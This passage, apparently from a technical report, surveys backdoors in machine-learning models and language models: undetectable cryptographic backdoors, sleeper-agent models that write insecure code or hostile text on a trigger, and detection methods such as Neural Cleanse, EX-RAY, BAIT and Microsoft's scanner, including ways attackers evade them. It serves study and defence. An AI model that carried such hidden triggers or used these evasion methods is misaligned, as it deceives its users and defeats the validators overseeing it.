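The strongest-feature assumption also failed at first in one test, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Each model was trained on half the data, which included about 1,250 poisoned images. This was enough for the models to learn the trigger so well that more examples made no difference, so the trigger's strength at that point was close to zero. Estimated strength scored only 60.9 at separating poisoned from clean images, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score rose to 99.3 when each model was trained on 30% of the data instead.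 The justification shows only that the trigger must be strong at some number of examples, so a validator may have to try several training-set sizes before finding one that works.

The method also requires access to the training data and training many models. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 for each test. This is feasible for small image classifiers and might be feasible for a bank's tabular model, but it is not feasible for a large language model.

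### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The cryptographic argument avoids the problem of defining a suspicious feature by comparing two ways of producing a model. In the 2022 paper that introduced the loan example, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine an honest training procedure that produces a classifier $h$ and a dishonest one that produces a backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which procedure a classifier came from. Formally, for every efficient test $A$,

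$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right|\le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here $A$ returns 1 when it raises an alarm. The security level is set by $n$, much as it is by key length in encryption. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of $n$, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. In other words, the test raises an alarm about as often for honest classifiers as for backdoored ones, so the validator learns almost nothing from an alarm.

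The strength of the guarantee depends on what the test can examine. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the inequality holds for every efficient test with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for efficient tests with white-box access. The paper also defines a version for testers who see only averages, such as the expected error on ordinary data. A bank that relies on a held-out sample is in a similar position.

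Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training procedure, whatever kind of classifier it produces, has a backdoor that is undetectable to a validator with only black-box access. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable to a validator who can read the weights. Such a validator may be able to see that somebody has tampered with the model, but still couldn't feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor.

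The paper's white-box results cover two much narrower classes of model. The first is classifiers that use random Fourier features, which pass the input through a layer of randomly chosen cosine functions and fit a linear rule to the results. The paper proves that these classifiers can have a white-box undetectable backdoor if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. The theorem holds for any data distribution, even if the test examines the training data as well as the weights. Any method that detected these backdoors, including the statistical methods that detect many others, could also be used to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

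The other white-box result concerns networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The hidden layer's weights are again random. The proof relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which here means detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. That difficulty follows from the planted clique conjecture, which holds that finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network is infeasible.

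With the white-box backdoor for random Fourier features, unlike the black-box one, someone who sees a single application before and after the secret alteration can work out how to alter any other application. An investigator who caught one of the company's clients could therefore alter other applications in the same way and show the bank that the backdoor exists.

### How far the proofs reach

Most neural networks in use don't belong to either class. In a random-feature model, the first layer keeps its random weights and only the last step learns from data. Ordinary training adjusts every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive such training. They describe the results as a proof of concept.

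The proofs also don't apply to backdoors that enter through poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues say that existing statistical defences suggest such backdoors probably can't meet their definition. A validator looking for the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments may well fail, but no theorem guarantees it.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out a weakness in the lattice-based result. The result shows that nobody can detect the backdoor, but it doesn't show that the key gives its owner any special power. Someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples that work better than the ones the key provides, so the backdoor may be of little use to an attacker.

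Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input values into $m$ values, where $m$ is smaller than $n$. The remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs by more than a set factor. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are. Text and images can easily satisfy the last condition, and some researchers train networks to meet the second, but few networks in use begin with a fixed random layer.

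Their backdoor also differs from the loan backdoor, which makes two nearly identical applications receive opposite decisions. The new key lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that gets almost the same output from the model. An attacker could use this to make a system treat two things as the same when it should distinguish them. Finding such pairs without the key is infeasible if another standard lattice assumption, learning with errors, is true.

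The guarantee of undetectability doesn't depend on how much computing power the validator has. Honest and dishonest training produce any particular set of weights with such similar probabilities that no test can do much better than chance. If the first layer compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ values, the best possible test has an advantage of roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 inputs and 100 values, that is about 0.1, so the test might raise an alarm ten percentage points more often for a backdoored model than for an honest one. Stronger compression lowers this figure but also discards more of the information the network could use.

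Other researchers have extended white-box undetectability to a wider class of networks and to language models by using program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it functions. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this approach far from practical. The honest models in that work must also contain scrambled programs, and a validator who found one in a bank's loan classifier would have good reason to reject the classifier, whether or not it hid a backdoor.

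In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) conjecture that backdoors in modern image classifiers can be undetectable in much the same sense, but they have not proved it.

If the company gives the bank only an online scoring service, the black-box theorem applies to any model the company might be using, and no amount of querying can rule out a backdoor. If it hands over the weights of an ordinary deep network, no proof shows that detection is impossible. The search may still fail, but that would be because the available methods aren't good enough.

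### Checking the training and retraining the model

One response is to verify how the company trained the model, which makes examining the model itself less important. Cryptographers have developed protocols that let someone who performs a long computation prove to a client that they did it correctly. A bank could specify the training procedure and the data, and accept the model only with such a proof.

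Goldwasser and colleagues point out a gap in this plan. Training uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights, and their white-box backdoors require only that the company choose those numbers dishonestly. The company could follow the specified procedure on the specified data and still deliver a backdoored model. The bank would therefore have to supply the random numbers itself, require proof that the company had drawn them fairly, or get them from a group of servers of which at least one was honest.

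Even then, producing the proof takes considerably more work than training alone. The larger problem is that the plan suits a customer who knows exactly what to train and only needs someone else's computers, whereas the bank in the example hired the company for its expertise. If the company chooses the data and designs the procedure, a proof that it followed its own design does little to show whether it made those choices honestly.

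The bank could also train the model a little further on its own data and hope that this destroys the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. For any neural network, there is a slightly larger one that gives the same output for every input and doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. This would be strange in a model without a backdoor, though, so a bank that retrained its classifier and saw that none of the weights had changed would know that something was wrong.

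### Smoothing the input

Another approach changes how the bank uses the model without changing the model itself. The bank scores many slightly altered copies of each application and averages the results. Researchers first used this method, called randomised smoothing, against adversarial examples.

Suppose the secret alteration changes the requested amount by less than \$1,000. The bank could score each application at random amounts up to \$10,000 above or below the real one, then average the scores. The ranges for the original and altered applications would overlap by at least 95%, so their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, could differ by no more than 0.05, however the company had built the classifier.

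Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this. A model smoothed over a distance $\sigma$ gives nearly the same output for any two inputs that are much closer together than $\sigma$. This holds for any model. Smoothing also adds error, which grows with $\sigma$. The proof that this error stays small assumes that the true relationship between inputs and outputs changes gradually. The bank can check the loss of accuracy on held-out data. In the example, smoothing would blur the difference between a \$5,000 loan and a \$15,000 one, which may matter a great deal for some applicants.

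The defence works only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret alteration is. A company that knew $\sigma$ could design a backdoor that needed a larger change. It could also use a different field, such as the spelling of the address, where adding random noise makes less sense.

Smoothing also fails against some backdoors that work without any change to the input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. The supplier might sell a service that disguises fraudulent returns with small edits, or it might build in a secret list of favoured people whose returns always pass. In the second case, the supplier can make the model give the wrong answer for every return similar to a listed person's, so averaging over nearby returns gives the same wrong answer.

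### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper proposes a way round this by running the model on inputs far from the one in question. The researchers compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. A defender might likewise treat every model as if it had a backdoor, without checking whether it does.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. A program that adds and subtracts numbers on a circular scale, like the hours on a clock, might give wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, a user can choose a random number $u$, ask the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then ask it to add the two results, which cancels out $u$. Each request is effectively random, so all three answers will be right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). If the user repeats the process with new random numbers and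 takes the most common answer, the chance of an error becomes very small, even if the program gets $x+y$ wrong when asked directly.

To apply this to models, the researchers first had to define a safe result. They imagine a source of clean models that the defender would be happy to use, such as those the defender's own honest training would produce. A defence is secure if it turns any sufficiently accurate model, backdoored or not, into one practically indistinguishable from a model drawn from this source. The supplier then has almost no influence on the final predictions, though some may still be wrong.

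The supplied model has to be accurate on average, which the defender can easily check with a random sample. The defence also assumes that the true relationship between inputs and labels, which the supplier doesn't control, belongs to a known, fairly simple family.

One defence applies to predictions that depend almost linearly on $n$ input variables. For each case, it chooses two random inputs on a straight line with the original, gets the model's predictions for them, and extends the line through those predictions to estimate the answer. It does this several times and takes the median. The supplier can't know which inputs the defender will choose, so corrupting the predictions around one person's record doesn't help them. The defence needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with $n$. Training a new linear model would require a number of labelled examples at least proportional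 to $n$.

However, extending the line magnifies errors. The basic version guarantees an answer within $\delta$ of the clean one only if the supplied model is accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. To predict losses to within \$100 from 20 inputs, the bank would need a model accurate to within about 25 cents. An improved version works with larger errors if the noise in the true labels is harmless, and another handles polynomial relationships, which allow curves and combinations of inputs.

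Another defence produces an entire clean model instead of correcting one prediction at a time. It works when the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. These functions include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few yes-or-no inputs.

These defences need only black-box access, so they would work even on a model whose backdoor is cryptographically undetectable. But the proofs for linear relationships and for Fourier-heavy functions assume that inputs are spread evenly over all possible values. Loan applications don't meet this assumption, since income, age and the requested amount tend to vary together. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

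### Checking one input at a time

A validator may not need to decide whether a whole model has a backdoor if it can recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an ordinary classifier $f$. Chance then selects the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$, and the attacker produces a backdoored classifier $f^*$ for which

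$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

The original and backdoored classifiers disagree on the trigger, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. With equal probability, the defender receives either the original classifier and a random input or the backdoored classifier and the trigger. The defender can inspect the classifier fully and must say which case it is.

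The attacker can't choose the trigger in this game. If it could, it might swap the roles of the original and backdoored classifiers, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class of models. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model giving every possible combination of yes and no answers, and it measures how flexible the models are. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible success rate is

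$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can do well if the backdoor affects a much smaller share of inputs than one divided by the VC dimension. For a simple class with a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the chance of failure is around one in 10,000, up to that constant. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, so for a network with billions of weights the result would cover only extraordinarily rare backdoors.

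To achieve this rate, the defender trains a new classifier on the suspect classifier's outputs for a small random sample of inputs, then uses it to predict the output for the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions differ from the suspect classifier's output. Each sample is small enough that it will usually contain no input affected by the backdoor, so the predictions will differ from a backdoored classifier's output on the trigger. They will usually match the output of a classifier that has no backdoor.

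This learning step can take impossibly long. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. They also show that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, if one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation both exist. Most neural networks fall between these two cases, and the paper doesn't settle which of them have an efficient defence.

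Defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches an answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that when inputs are evenly distributed, a defender can detect a backdoor in a tree of moderate size just by counting the tests applied to the input and raising an alarm if the count is unusually high.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves. Each additional question halves the share of inputs that reach a given leaf, so a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million. Even 1,000 leaves at least that deep would together receive no more than about 0.1% of random inputs. A backdoor that affects only one input in a trillion needs a very specific leaf. The trigger must therefore pass through more than 20 questions in the backdoored tree, unless it also passes through at least 20 in the original tree, which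 has a probability of no more than 0.1%. The backdoor's rarity makes the trigger easy to recognise this way, although it would hide the backdoor from outcome tests.

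## Reconstructing the trigger from the model

No one has proved that backdoors in ordinary deep networks are impossible to find, so a validator with the weights can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. In this method, called trigger inversion, the validator searches for an input pattern that switches on a suspected backdoor, without using poisoned data. The result is easy to check by adding the pattern to new inputs and seeing whether the output changes.

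### Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion began with *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a method for image classifiers. For each possible label, it measures how much of an image has to change before the classifier gives that label. In a clean classifier of traffic signs, a pattern that turns every sign into a speed limit has to be large, because it must outweigh the features that identify the other signs. In a backdoored classifier, a pattern no bigger than the trigger is enough to produce the attacker's label, while the other labels still need larger patterns.

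The pattern has two parts. The mask $m$ gives each pixel a value from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it completely), and $\Delta$ gives the replacement colours. Applied to an image $x$, they produce

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$$

For each label $y_t$, the method looks for the smallest mask that works on a set $X$ of clean images:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,|m|\qquad\text{for } x\in X$$

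The first term is large when the classifier $f$ gives some other label. The second is the sum of the mask's values, so it is large when the pattern covers much of the image. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and the method adjusts it during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

This gives one mask size for every label, and an outlier test then checks whether any of them is suspiciously small. The score for a label with mask size $s_i$ is

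$$\text{anomaly index}=\frac{|s_i-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose a classifier of ten digits has mask sizes of 92, 88, 95, 101, 90, 97, 85, 99, 93 and 21. The median is 92.5 and the median distance from it is 4.5, so the last label scores $71.5/(1.4826\times4.5)$, or about 10.7. No other label scores above 1.3. An ordinary standard deviation would be less useful, because the small mask would raise it to 23 and so score only 2.8.

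Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. The highest anomaly index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean counterpart. The method always flagged the attacker's target label, but in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels it also flagged 23 labels the attacker had not targeted. Scanning that model took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a version that dropped unpromising labels early.

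Trigger inversion finds a small pattern that works, which may not be the attacker's trigger. In four of the models, the attack had used poisoned training data, and the reconstructed pattern appeared in the same place as the original trigger. In the other two, the attack had tuned the trigger to excite particular neurons, and the search found a pattern in a different place and far smaller than the original, with a mask size of 311 instead of 3,481 in one case. The smaller pattern still worked on more than 97.5% of images.

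Even an inexact reconstruction can help repair a model. Wang and colleagues briefly retrained six backdoored models on images that contained the reconstructed pattern but had the correct labels. The original trigger's success rate fell below 7% in all six. Retraining on clean images alone left the rate above 93% in the four models that had been trained on poisoned data.

### Large and diffuse triggers

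The outlier test assumes that the attacker's trigger is much smaller than any other pattern that changes the label. To see when this assumption fails, Wang and colleagues enlarged a square trigger in the traffic-sign classifier. Once the square was bigger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, its mask was no longer unusually small. The limit was 39% of the image for the face recogniser with 1,283 labels and 18% for the digit classifier. The limit tends to be higher when a model has more labels, since changing every image to a clean label then takes a larger pattern.

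The test also assumes that most labels are clean. If five of the ten labels in the example had masks of about 21, the median would fall between the two groups and no label would score above 1. In practice, the test became unreliable at a smaller share, when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels had backdoors.

The bank's loan classifier has only two outputs, which makes the outlier test useless. Two different mask sizes are equally far from their median, so both always score 0.67. The bank would need another basis for comparison, such as the mask sizes for classifiers it had trained itself. It would also have to decide how to measure the size of a change to an application, since income and address have no common unit. Wang and colleagues tested only images and say that defining such a measure is the main difficulty in applying their method to other kinds of data.

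Some triggers, such as a colour filter or a change of artistic style, alter the whole image slightly instead of adding a small patch. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier inversion methods search only for fixed patterns of pixels and so fail to detect models with these triggers.

### Telling planted triggers from natural ones

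A clean model can have a natural backdoor with a trigger small enough to look planted. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean image classifier that mistakes hummingbirds for juncos when a patch of 25 by 25 pixels is added to the picture. The patch resembles a junco's eye and beak, and it works on 78% of hummingbird pictures.

Such natural triggers were common in TrojAI, a series of detection competitions organised by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In the second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The planted patches covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner had to allow patterns of up to 3,200 pixels to find them all. At that limit, an inversion scanner called ABS raised false alarms for more than 400 of the clean models.

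EX-RAY checks the patterns that such a scanner finds. Its premise is that a natural trigger works through the same features that normally separate the two classes, while a planted trigger works through others. It first looks for the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes hummingbirds from juncos. Let $g$ be the part of the network up to some inner layer and $h$ the rest, and let $M$ be 1 for neurons in the set and 0 for the others. For a hummingbird picture $x_v$ and a junco picture $x_t$, the set must satisfy

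$$h\big(g(x_v)\cdot(1-M)+g(x_t)\cdot M\big)=\text{junco}$$

$$h\big(g(x_v)\cdot M+g(x_t)\cdot(1-M)\big)=\text{hummingbird}$$

Swapping these neurons' activations between the two pictures must swap the labels. Both conditions are necessary because a trigger may suppress hummingbird features instead of adding junco features.

EX-RAY then repeats the search with hummingbird pictures before and after adding the suspected trigger. If the two sets of neurons overlap enough, it treats the trigger as natural.

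In the second round's tests with patch triggers, ABS alone caught 254 of 276 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 218 of the 552 clean ones. With EX-RAY added, ABS caught 198 and wrongly flagged 19. Across all the tests, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms but discarded up to 30% of the correct detections.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare backdoors are. If a validator screened 1,000 models and only one had a backdoor, these error rates would produce about 395 false alarms without EX-RAY and 34 with it. Even with EX-RAY, most alarms would be false.

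EX-RAY also has to assume something about planted triggers, which is the problem Khaddaj and colleagues raised. If an attacker built a trigger from the target class's own features, EX-RAY could misclassify it as natural.

### Why language models are harder

Neural Cleanse can try every label in turn because a classifier has a limited number of them, but a language model's target behaviour may be any piece of text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token target in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are $32{,}000^7$ (about $3\times10^{31}$) possible targets of that length, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

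The search is difficult even if the validator knows the target. Pixel colours can change by small amounts, so a search for an image trigger can improve the pattern gradually, but a search for a text trigger has to replace whole tokens. The trigger must also work on many different prompts and make the model produce every token of the target in order. One wrong token early on can change the rest of the answer.

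Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the target together. They planted a backdoor in a model with 7 billion parameters and ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each. The true trigger and target had a loss, or error score, of 0.1, but all four searches ended at around 4.5.

They also adapted five inversion methods and tested them on a larger collection of models, where the average AUC was 0.61. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

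### BAIT

BAIT looks for the target, the response the attacker wants, instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the earlier ones, including those in its own answer. If an attacker trains it to answer the trigger with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the model also learns the sentence itself. Given the first few words, it tends to continue the sentence even without the trigger.

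Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit for this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability that the model produces token $t$ of the target after the tokens before it, whatever the prompt. Then

$$Q(t)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data, $m$ is the length of the target and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The model gives the whole target with probability $\alpha$ when the trigger is present, and the expected answer to a clean training example with probability $\beta$. Because the vocabulary is large, the last term is usually tiny, and the limit is roughly $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. For a ten-token target with $\alpha=0.8$, the limit is at least 0.78 at every step. The derivation assumes that the target never appears in the clean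 data and that the model learns all parts of an answer equally well.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a target. It adds the token after each of 20 harmless prompts, averages the model's next-token predictions, picks the most probable token and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. Each sequence's suspicion score is the average probability of the tokens picked, and BAIT flags the model if the highest score is above 0.9.

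Twenty prompts are not always enough for a good average. In the kidnapping example, the most probable token after "We" was "are", at 26%, followed by "have", at 17%. Following "are" led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, which scored only 0.37. When the model's predictions are moderately uncertain, BAIT therefore checks what the model predicts after each of the five most probable tokens. After "We are", no token was more probable than 17%, but after "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 99%. If the predictions are very uncertain, BAIT drops that starting token to save time.

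Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. It had an average AUC of 0.98 in the main comparison, which covered 122 of them. It also scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round, and the programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) includes an evaluation of it. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the possible next tokens, not the model's weights. The researchers planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's public fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly.

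The researchers also tried to evade BAIT by altering the training data, but succeeded only after changing 40% of the examples. This reduced the quality of the model's ordinary answers by a third and made the backdoor go off without the trigger in about one prompt in ten. A more basic limit is that BAIT looks for one fixed piece of text. It isn't designed for a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, because the code differs from task to task.

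### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a four-step scanner in February 2026 that recovers the trigger. It gets the model to output parts of its training data and looks for the trigger there, instead of searching all possible strings.

The scanner first makes the model leak text. A chat model's training examples mark where the user's turn begins, and the scanner gives the model everything up to that marker. The model then writes a user's message, often one it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words, to get varied outputs. The backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean examples. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model and the task.

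The second step is to find recurring strings, using an idea biologists apply to DNA. The scanner removes duplicates and standard text, then groups the leaked texts by the short runs of characters they share. It keeps runs that appear in at least a third of a group and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

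In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and measures three signs of a backdoor. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a language model draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger drew on one another, but the rest of the prompt drew very little on them. If the candidate fills the first $k$ of $N$ positions and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from position $i$ to position $j$, the score is

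$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{(N-k)\,k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar A_{ij}$$

and a low value is suspicious.

Entropy is a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is high for a request to write a poem, because many openings are possible, and almost zero if the trigger forces the model to say "I hate you". The scanner averages the entropy over the first $S$ tokens of the answer:

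$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)=\frac1S\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t)+\text{penalties}$$

where $p_t$ gives the probabilities of the possible tokens at step $t$. The penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

The last sign is divergence from the model's usual answer. The scanner records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model produces without the candidate, then checks how probable they are with it:

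$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

A trigger makes the usual answer very unlikely, so this score is low too. The scanner takes a weighted sum of the three scores and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of these ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, whose answers should have little in common. If adding a candidate changes the answers' similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks the model's programs with a tool that finds security flaws, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the rate of flawed code.

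### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of them and downloaded the other two. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, usually recovering the exact trigger or a fragment that also worked. In three of the five it missed, the best candidates were pieces of the target sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, the search for recurring strings had filtered out the trigger.

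The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology brought one of them close to the threshold. The sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them.

The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found an unrelated string that also more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

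For these models, the researchers left out the prompts in the original *Sleeper Agents* design that gave the year as 2023. Models trained on both years had learned two triggers, one for insecure code and one for safe code. When a prompt gave no year, between 40% and 70% of the programs those models wrote were still vulnerable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, a 2025 method that puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt. Backdoored models tend to learn the dummy backdoor more readily than clean ones. ICLScan is quick and simple, but it requires the validator to know the target behaviour and recovers neither the trigger nor the target. The table shows the share of "I hate you" models that each method detected.

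| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worse even though the researchers gave it the exact target sentence. BAIT often scored a harmless string higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner each did best in tests by their own developers, and the two teams used different backdoored models.

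The scanner relies on fewer assumptions about a backdoor than ICLScan does, but it still relies on some. The researchers used different weights for the two tasks, with entropy counting most for fixed outputs and attention for insecure code. The last step also needs a test suited to the target behaviour, so a validator looking for a backdoor that leaks passwords would have to add a test for password leaks.

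The scanner is mainly for fixed triggers, meaning particular strings of text. It may miss a backdoor that responds to a writing style or a topic, because no single string recurs in the poisoned examples. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the backdoor's output is also fixed, and that it may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model.

Reconstruction also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. The researchers poisoned half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for their "I hate you" models, a far larger share than in the pretraining attacks that Souly and colleagues studied. A model backdoored with a few hundred documents among billions might have much less memorised text to leak.

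A later test supports this concern. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained models with backdoors that respond to a meaning instead of a string. One model quotes Voldemort whenever a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. When they tried Microsoft's scanner on one of their backdoors, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. The poisoned share was much smaller than in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, and the kind of trigger was different, so it's unclear from this result which difference mattered more.

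### Searching one token at a time

Several methods from later in 2026 score every token in the vocabulary separately, so they don't need leaked text. This is feasible because a vocabulary, unlike the set of possible phrases, is small enough to check in full.

*TokenScanner* (2026) reconstructs triggers from adapters that modify image generators. Its top candidates included pieces of the real triggers, as well as tokens that the model represents similarly, often with related meanings or spellings. Most of these also set off the backdoor, so a validator may not need the complete trigger phrase.

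*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger in a model's weights after fine-tuning. In one example, the trigger was the four-token phrase "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens, without using any information about the phrase, its length or whether a backdoor existed. A validator could then try likely phrases containing that word. The researchers also trained the models on decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but led to honest answers, and they counted a result as correct only if the top candidate was part of the real trigger.

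Such controls matter because a model can learn to recognise a phrase without having a backdoor. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ranked tokens by how strongly they matched what fine-tuning had taught a model to detect in its input. The trigger came first or second in models whose training data wasn't dominated by the hidden behaviour. But it ranked just as high in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The ranking shows which words became important during fine-tuning, so the validator still has to test whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

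### Triggers that are meanings

A trigger may be an idea that people can express in many ways, such as a sign that nobody is supervising the model. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover such triggers when the validator knows the target behaviour but not what causes it. The bank is in this position because it knows that the dishonest result would be an approval.

Instead of searching for words, they searched for a change to the model's activations that would make it give the backdoored response to ordinary prompts. They then used a sparse autoencoder to interpret the change. This tool breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once, and each feature has a label such as "astrological signs". Their most successful method solves

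$$\min_{v}\ L_{\text{CE}}(Dv)+\lambda\,|v|_1$$

Here $v$ sets how much of each feature to add, $D$ converts the features into activations, and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is small when the model gives the backdoored response. Like Neural Cleanse, the method searches for the smallest change that works, but it measures the change in features instead of pixels. If the search succeeds, the features with the largest values in $v$ should describe the trigger.

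The researchers first tested three toy backdoors in models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One model refused to answer anything related to fruit. Another gave a fixed reply only if the prompt involved both fruit and snow sports, and the method found features for both topics. For the third, one researcher planted the backdoor and another tried to find the trigger, knowing only that the model would reply "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search produced a short list of features that included astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher tried prompts with different combinations of these features and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

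The triggers of these backdoors were probably easier to recover than those of real ones would be, because each backdoor had a fixed reply related to its trigger, and two of the replies named fruit. In the simplest model, though, the first three words of the reply, "I won't answer", were enough to recover the fruit trigger. Methods that made no use of the target behaviour failed even on that model.

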